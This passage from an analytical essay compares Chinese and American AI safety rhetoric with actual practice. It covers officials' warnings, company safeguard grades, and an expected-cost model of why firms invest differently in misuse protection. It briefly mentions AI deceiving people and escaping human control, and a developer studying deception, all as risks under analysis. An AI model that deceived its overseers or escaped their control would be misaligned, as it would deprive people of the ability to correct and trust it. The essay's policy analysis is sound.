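The essay is good evidence that the Party permits discussion of human extinction, and that not all Chinese officials dismiss it as an American fantasy. It is weaker evidence of a change in policy. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, but it contains no call for slower development. The journal published it days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may also have had diplomacy in mind. After the meeting, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's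 short account gave little further detail.

The essay warned mainly about what AI might do on its own. A developer could take the essay seriously and respond by studying deception, as Z.ai had apparently begun to do, without changing how its model answers questions about biology.

### How much the statements are worth

Officials who speak at an international conference want to persuade foreigners. Xi used the Shanghai speech to present China as a partner for developing countries, and showing a responsible attitude to risk helps with that. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told DigiChina that it was unclear whether the new emphasis on safety was "strategic or opportunistic". Xi's sharper warning on 8 July deserves somewhat more weight because he was speaking to Chinese scientists.

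Chinese scholars make a similar criticism of Western statements. An essay from CISS, a think tank at Tsinghua University, argues that talk of existential risk draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes American companies seem essential to controlling them. The essay treats China's preferred description of AI safety, "a global public good", as a challenge to Western dominance. Governments and companies on both sides have reasons to describe risk in ways that suit them.

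Private conversations avoid some of this posturing. Labenz and Graylin both attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026 but heard different things. Company managers told Labenz that they cared about weapons risks, while people close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that such misuse got comparatively little attention and that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Both accounts may be accurate, since company managers and people close to regulators have different jobs. Neither account names its sources, so readers can't check what was said or ask the speakers what they have done about the risks.

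Warnings are a poor guide to safeguards in America too. Elon Musk once put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, and he told a court in 2026 that it could kill everyone, yet his company, xAI, received a failing grade for safety. Mistral also received a failing grade, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls many warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". The Future of Life Institute concludes that the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to their conduct.

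Chinese officials' past actions are better evidence of their priorities than their statements. According to Cognitive Revolution, they kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while they wrote the first standards. They were willing to delay a promising industry over a risk they cared about, and the resulting rules dealt mainly with content. A draft cybercrime law may signal broader priorities, since it would require monitoring for the mass production of malicious code. The warnings about biological weapons have not yet led to a comparable delay or legal duty.

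### Beliefs and incentives

Two companies can believe the same thing about misuse and still protect their models very differently. What matters to each is roughly:

expected cost to the company = chance of a disaster × damage × share of the damage the company would bear

Suppose two companies each believe their model has a 1% chance each year of helping to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage from each model is $100 million a year. If lawsuits, regulators and lost customers would make the first company bear a tenth of the damage and the second a thousandth, their expected costs are $10 million and $100,000 a year. A safeguard that prevented the disaster and cost $1 million a year would pay for itself only at the first company.

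A Chinese developer of open-weight models is probably closer to the second company. Strangers run its models on servers it doesn't control, often abroad, and Chinese rules do not require testing for weapons misuse. American developers face more pressure from the courts, where families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots. These cases do not concern weapons, but they give companies reason to think they might be held legally responsible for what their models tell users. Incentives can't explain everything, however, because xAI operates under the same courts and its safeguards have been much weaker than OpenAI's.

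Beliefs probably mattered more while Chinese models were well behind. Lu says Chinese decision-makers at that time treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority concern, and that their attitude changed as the models approached the frontier. That fits the timing of Z.ai's and Moonshot's first visible steps to address hacking.

Different beliefs about catastrophic risk explain weak safeguards less well in biology. Z.ai said it was guarding against biological misuse by its own employees even before it released GLM-5.2, which readily answered CAISI's biology questions. The company knew about the danger and had a team that could have trained the model to refuse more often, but no regulator was asking for this and few customers would have noticed.

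Weak misuse safeguards may be easier to change than disagreements about existential risk. Graylin and colleagues expect Chinese officials to be more receptive to proposals for stopping criminals from using AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks than to proposals based on loss of control. Officials can agree that a model shouldn't help someone make a nerve agent even if they doubt that AI will ever escape human control.
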